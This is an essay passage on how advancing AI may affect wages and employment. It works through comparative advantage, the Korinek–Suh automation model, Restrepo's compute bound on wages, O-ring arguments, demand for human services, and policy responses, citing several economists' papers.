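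No AI can yet do everything. Epoch found in tests that the best models still fall short of its own employees on research tasks, and robots are well behind software. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* therefore assumes that many workers can still change occupation. In its most extreme scenario, AI makes national output 32% higher by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is then 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations grows faster and people move into them.

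Any work that general-purpose AI leaves for people might not last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides this work into physical work and work whose results are hard to measure, and predicts that both will shrink. AI learns most easily where someone can score its attempts, so better measurement would let it learn more kinds of work.

### Horses and people

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prize-winning economist, warned that human workers might lose their place in production as farm horses had when tractors arrived. Horses had prospered in the railway age because railways carried more goods, which horses hauled to and from the station. But complementing the railways didn't protect horses when motor vehicles took over that hauling too.

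The economist Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that horses could still pull things after cars appeared, and their feed was getting cheaper. But they also needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and owners could put both to more profitable use, so a horse's work was worth less than the cost of keeping it.

The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, own assets, vote and buy things. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but most people much richer, because people also receive dividends, rent and government payments. They compare future workers to the children who once worked on farms and in factories. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and the children were better off. Over the past century, public social spending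 in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of national output to between 15% and 35%.

Barnett and his co-authors run a company that wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They admit that people who own almost nothing could go hungry, but think the risk is small in rich democracies. Their argument is stronger for a Danish pensioner than for a call-centre worker in a country that taxes few of the companies that own AI.

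The right to vote is a real advantage that most British handloom weavers lacked. Buying things helps workers much less, because people can only spend income they already have, and the owners of machines can spend money too. In any case, the reply concerns people's incomes rather than their work. Someone who lives on dividends from an automated factory may be comfortable without complementing the machines.

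### Comparative advantage in numbers

Many economists expect people to keep working even if AI is better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work that requires giving up the least other work. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 designs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make half a design. In the time it takes to make one design, the AI could write five reports, but the person could write only two. The person should therefore make designs, even though the AI makes them 40 times as fast.

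Suppose customers want ten designs and as many reports as possible. Alone, the AI spends half an hour on the designs and writes 50 reports in the other half. If a person works for an hour and makes half a design, the AI saves 90 seconds and writes 2.5 more reports. If the person writes a report instead, the total rises by only one. So the person always has something useful to do.

But nobody would pay more for the person's hour than for the 0.025 AI-hours it saves. The most an employer would pay therefore depends on the price of an AI-hour:

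| Price of an AI-hour | Most a person could earn for an hour of designing | Most a person could earn for an hour of writing reports |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | $25.00 | $10.00 |
| $80 | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| $1 | $0.025 | $0.01 |

The person has a comparative advantage in designing in every row, but in the last row the work pays 2.5 cents an hour. Barnett likewise says that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. The forum post *Why I’m worried about job loss* adds that the principle cannot be used to predict how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

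Smith's case for high wages depends on an hour of AI work staying expensive. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering. If there isn't enough computing power for both, the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* also relies on AI being limited by computing power while people are limited by time.

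If someone can buy more computing power for $500, the AI can do both jobs. The patient then gains $500 by paying for an appointment with the AI, but would gain only $200 from seeing the human doctor for free.

Smith answers that cheaper AI makes society richer, so people think of more uses for it and AI's time never becomes worthless. That may be true, but wages depend on the price of extra computing power, and competing suppliers push that price down towards the cost of making it. He notes that the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, which might keep chips scarce. But computing power has become far cheaper over the same decades. Smith says only that well-paid work for everyone is possible. When he republished the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres taking too much of the land and energy people need.

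A wage of 2.5 cents an hour would be less alarming if everything else became cheap too. When an AI-hour costs $1, a design costs 5 cents, so an hour of designing still earns enough to buy half a design, which is what the person could make in that hour without AI. The danger comes from goods that AI doesn't make cheaper, such as food grown on land that someone else wants for a data centre.

### Wages just before full automation

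Korinek and Suh model what happens to pay as machines approach the point where they can do everything. In their model, the economy needs every kind of task, and one kind is a poor substitute for another. Machines can do the simpler tasks and people do the rest. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the number of workers, human labour stays scarce only while:

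Φ < K ÷ (K + L)

In one of their examples, there are ten units of machinery for each worker. It is easiest to see the pattern by working out output and wages from their formulas, with both set to 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 |
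| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise nearly sevenfold as automation advances, then lose about 85% of their value while almost a tenth of tasks are still done only by people. An observer who stopped at 82% automation would have seen only evidence that machines complement labour. When half of tasks are automated, each machine task gets ten times as much work as each human task, so the shortage of human work limits the economy. As automation advances, the same number of people are concentrated in fewer tasks. By 91%, each human task gets as much work as each machine task, and another worker is worth no more than another machine.

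The amount of machinery can also grow, which makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how quickly investment grows relative to automation, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it indefinitely. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before year 20. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

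Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even in the slow scenario. When a tenth of income goes to the owners of minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. But if AI also speeds up research, every worker and machine becomes more productive, so wages can rise again after the collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but don't model them together.

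These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Korinek and Suh chose the speed of automation instead of estimating it. They argue that full automation is possible because the human brain has finite computing capacity, which limits how complex human tasks can be. That is a good reason to think a limit exists, but it doesn't show how close machines are to it. The more robust result is that wages could be high today even if a collapse were near.

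### What human skill is worth in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy with AGI and ever more computing power. He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, which he says probably includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. Supplementary work is valuable but not essential to growth, and he suggests it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and academic economics.

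Restrepo shows that machines will eventually do all the essential work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people did an essential task, the amount they could do would limit economic growth, and the price of their work would rise until it was worth using computing power instead. People may permanently keep some inessential work, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

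A person's wage then equals, at most, the value of the computing power that would replace them:

wage ≤ value of one unit of computing power × units needed to do the person's work

Pay equals the limit for people who do the same essential work as machines, which extends the example of the designer's 0.025 AI-hours to the whole economy. People who do only inessential work earn less than the limit, since employers would otherwise automate it. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with output, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

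Estimates that Restrepo cites suggest roughly when this would matter. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match all of the world's roughly eight billion people, computing power would have to grow between 80,000 and eight million times, which would take 33 to 46 years if it doubled every two years. If AI needed only a thousandth of a brain's computing power to do the same work, the growth would take about 20 years less.

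Until then, computing power would be scarce compared with human brains, and Smith's argument for high wages would be somewhat persuasive. In the newsletter Empiricrafting, the economist Andrey Fradkin doubts for a similar reason that we can learn much about the next 100 years from Restrepo's long-run results. Fradkin's co-author, Seth Benzell, sees a 71% chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

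Restrepo is fairly optimistic about total wages. He imagines a group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce as they did before. They would earn their old wages there, so workers as a whole must earn at least that much if they choose to stay in the AI economy. But the people in the zone would need land and energy, and would have to outbid AI's owners for them.

Barnett thinks they would eventually lose that contest. In a pre-industrial economy, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because workers died and the survivors' labour became scarcer. AI workers don't need food, so this wouldn't stop wages from falling. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. Restrepo replies that AI will help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people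 own land as well as their labour, and that their total income from the two would still rise, but this is less reassuring for people who own no land.

### The last human task

A more hopeful argument starts from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. Autor used it to explain why automation can make the remaining human steps more valuable. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, makes a related argument about weak links, the scarce inputs that limit total output. Suppose an economy spends 2% of its income on software, and other goods are poor substitutes for it. Under one common estimate of substitutability, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%, because everything else would still be scarce.

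AI can raise a worker's hourly pay even when it takes over 90% of the work. Consider an engineer who spends nine hours drafting a building report and one hour inspecting the building, and sells the report for $500, or $50 an hour. Suppose an AI can then draft the report for $50. The engineer can now inspect ten buildings in the time one report used to take. If the price stayed at $500, the engineer would earn $450 for each hour of inspection after paying for the draft. Competition between engineers would probably push the price down, but even at $150 they would earn $100 an hour, twice as much as before.

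Next, a drone becomes able to inspect buildings for $20. A report now costs $70 to produce without an engineer. Nobody will pay a person more than $20 for an inspection, so the engineer's pay falls at once from $100 an hour to $20 or less. Restrepo finds the same sudden drop when progress in algorithms, rather than a shortage of computing power, determines what machines can do. High pay for the last human task also gives inventors a strong reason to automate it.

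Some of the engineers might have lost their jobs even before the drone arrived. Unless sales rise tenfold, some will have no reports to work on, and competition for the available work will drive pay down.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation lets people concentrate on the remaining tasks. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time between them. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and a worker who spent all day on one of them would do it perfectly, for a quality of 1. Splitting the day evenly gives each task a quality of 0.5 and the product a quality of 0.25. If a machine does the first task at 0.5, the worker can spend the whole day on the second, and the product's quality doubles to 0.5. A machine that does the first task at 0.3, worse than the worker's 0.5, still raises the product's quality to 0.3.

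This also makes the worker harder to replace. At first, a machine had to reach 0.5 to match the worker on the second task, but now it has to be perfect. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that add up the risk to each task separately will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. Their argument helps explain why radiologists and programmers are still in demand even though AI does much of their former work. But it applies only to partial automation, because it depends on people keeping at least one task that matters.

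Even if people remain better than AI at one last task, they may not be worth employing. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which people keep their advantage in skill, but adding them to an organisation makes it harder to coordinate. Small human firms survive at first. Once AI systems coordinate well enough, large AI firms undercut them, human employers disappear, and wages fall to whatever people can earn outside those firms. Similarly, if an expert improves each of a machine's decisions but takes a day to answer, the delay may outweigh the improvement.

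### Work that people want from people

Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job equally well. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses one thing that might remain scarce, the "relational sector", where contact with a person is part of what the customer buys.

A preference for services provided by people could support high wages if it is strong enough. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. AI then raises income to 1,000, and people spend a tenth of that on services they will only accept from other people. Workers now receive 100. Their share has fallen from 60% to 10%, but their total pay has risen by two-thirds. Restrepo's limit on wages doesn't apply here, because computing power can't replace a worker when the customer specifically wants a human.

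Restrepo doubts that many preferences are that strong. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best therapists, was available at any hour and never got tired. He suggests that parents would not keep a sick child from a better AI doctor just because it lacked "the human touch". On this view, people prefer humans because machines cannot yet match the quality of their work, or can match it only at great expense.

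The evidence is mixed. Entries to correspondence chess tournaments are rising even though engines make it almost impossible to win, and people still watch grandmasters who would lose to a chess engine on a phone. Sommeliers and tattooers became common enough for the census to list after machines had transformed most other work. But call-centre workers also provide human contact, and their numbers have been falling since 2023. People seem to value a human most when they care about who did something, as in sport, art or a wedding speech, and to accept a chatbot when they only want a result, such as a refund.

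Society can also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. But Korinek and Suh describe how these jobs might disappear. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving defendants to human judges. And if robots became indistinguishable from people, customers might not know whether a person or a machine was serving them.

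The need to hold someone accountable already preserves some human work, though often not many hours of it. Radiologists in the MASAI trial still read every mammogram, but did 44% less reading in total. If a law required a doctor to spend one minute approving a diagnosis that used to take 20 minutes, it would preserve a human decision but only 5% of the doctor's time. An insurer or the AI's developer could accept liability instead, and then an injured patient would have someone to sue even if no doctor had approved the diagnosis.

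Legal protection has drawbacks for everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give two examples of resistance that they think holds back progress: opposition to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Such a ban may protect lawyers' incomes, but it also leaves people who can't afford a lawyer without help.

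### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson treats complementarity as a choice. Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks this goal has led researchers to build machines that imitate people, and so replace them, when they could have built machines that help people do new things. Workers whom employers no longer need lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence to demand a share of the wealth. He calls this the Turing Trap because those workers then have no way to change the arrangement.

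This is a serious objection to the claim that people's votes and assets will protect them. Workers have often won concessions by threatening to stop work, but that threat no longer works if a machine can replace them the next day.

Brynjolfsson also argues that imitation is an unambitious goal. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and free time but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains since then came from doing things that nobody could do before. He thinks executives and governments are too inclined to replace workers, partly because the American tax system taxes labour more heavily than capital. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that AI research pursues autonomous systems that outperform people and neglects ways to support human creativity and cooperation.

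The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues offers some support, since young workers did worse in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude than in those where people work with it. But both groups use the same model, which is a problem for anyone hoping to secure complementarity through design. An engineer could build a loom that needed a skilled weaver, but a general-purpose model good enough to advise an accountant may need only a different instruction to do the accounts itself. An employer will give that instruction once it saves money.

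Taxes and regulations may work better than design because they can change what saves money. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government held automation to the speed that makes wages grow fastest. In their 20-year scenario, the government would not need to intervene until about year 14, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of the output it could have had. By then, automating the work and paying people an income from the proceeds would sacrifice far less output. A single country would also find the policy hard to maintain while its competitors automated freely.

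### How quickly organisations change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect people and organisations to slow the process without any such policy. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of AI progress will. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that in safety-critical fields its use lags decades behind invention.

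They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. That result is consistent with the trouble models had in Epoch's tests, but it's a poor guide to what models will do in five years.

Kapoor and colleagues don't think these obstacles are permanent, or that they should be. They want to know whether drug testing could be faster and more efficient, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. Their position therefore supports the view that people will remain necessary for a long time, but not that they always will.

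A long period would still help workers a great deal. A telephone operator in Lowell who was 18 when AT&T's engineers began recommending dial telephones was 40 by the time the city switched. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages may even rise forever if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up.

But AT&T could take its time because it had little competition. In a competitive market, a new firm can build its work around AI from the start and take a slow company's customers, as the AI firms do in *Organizing Intelligence*. Licences and legal duties keep such rivals out of hospitals and courts, so staff there may have decades to adapt, but translation agencies and software companies have no such protection.
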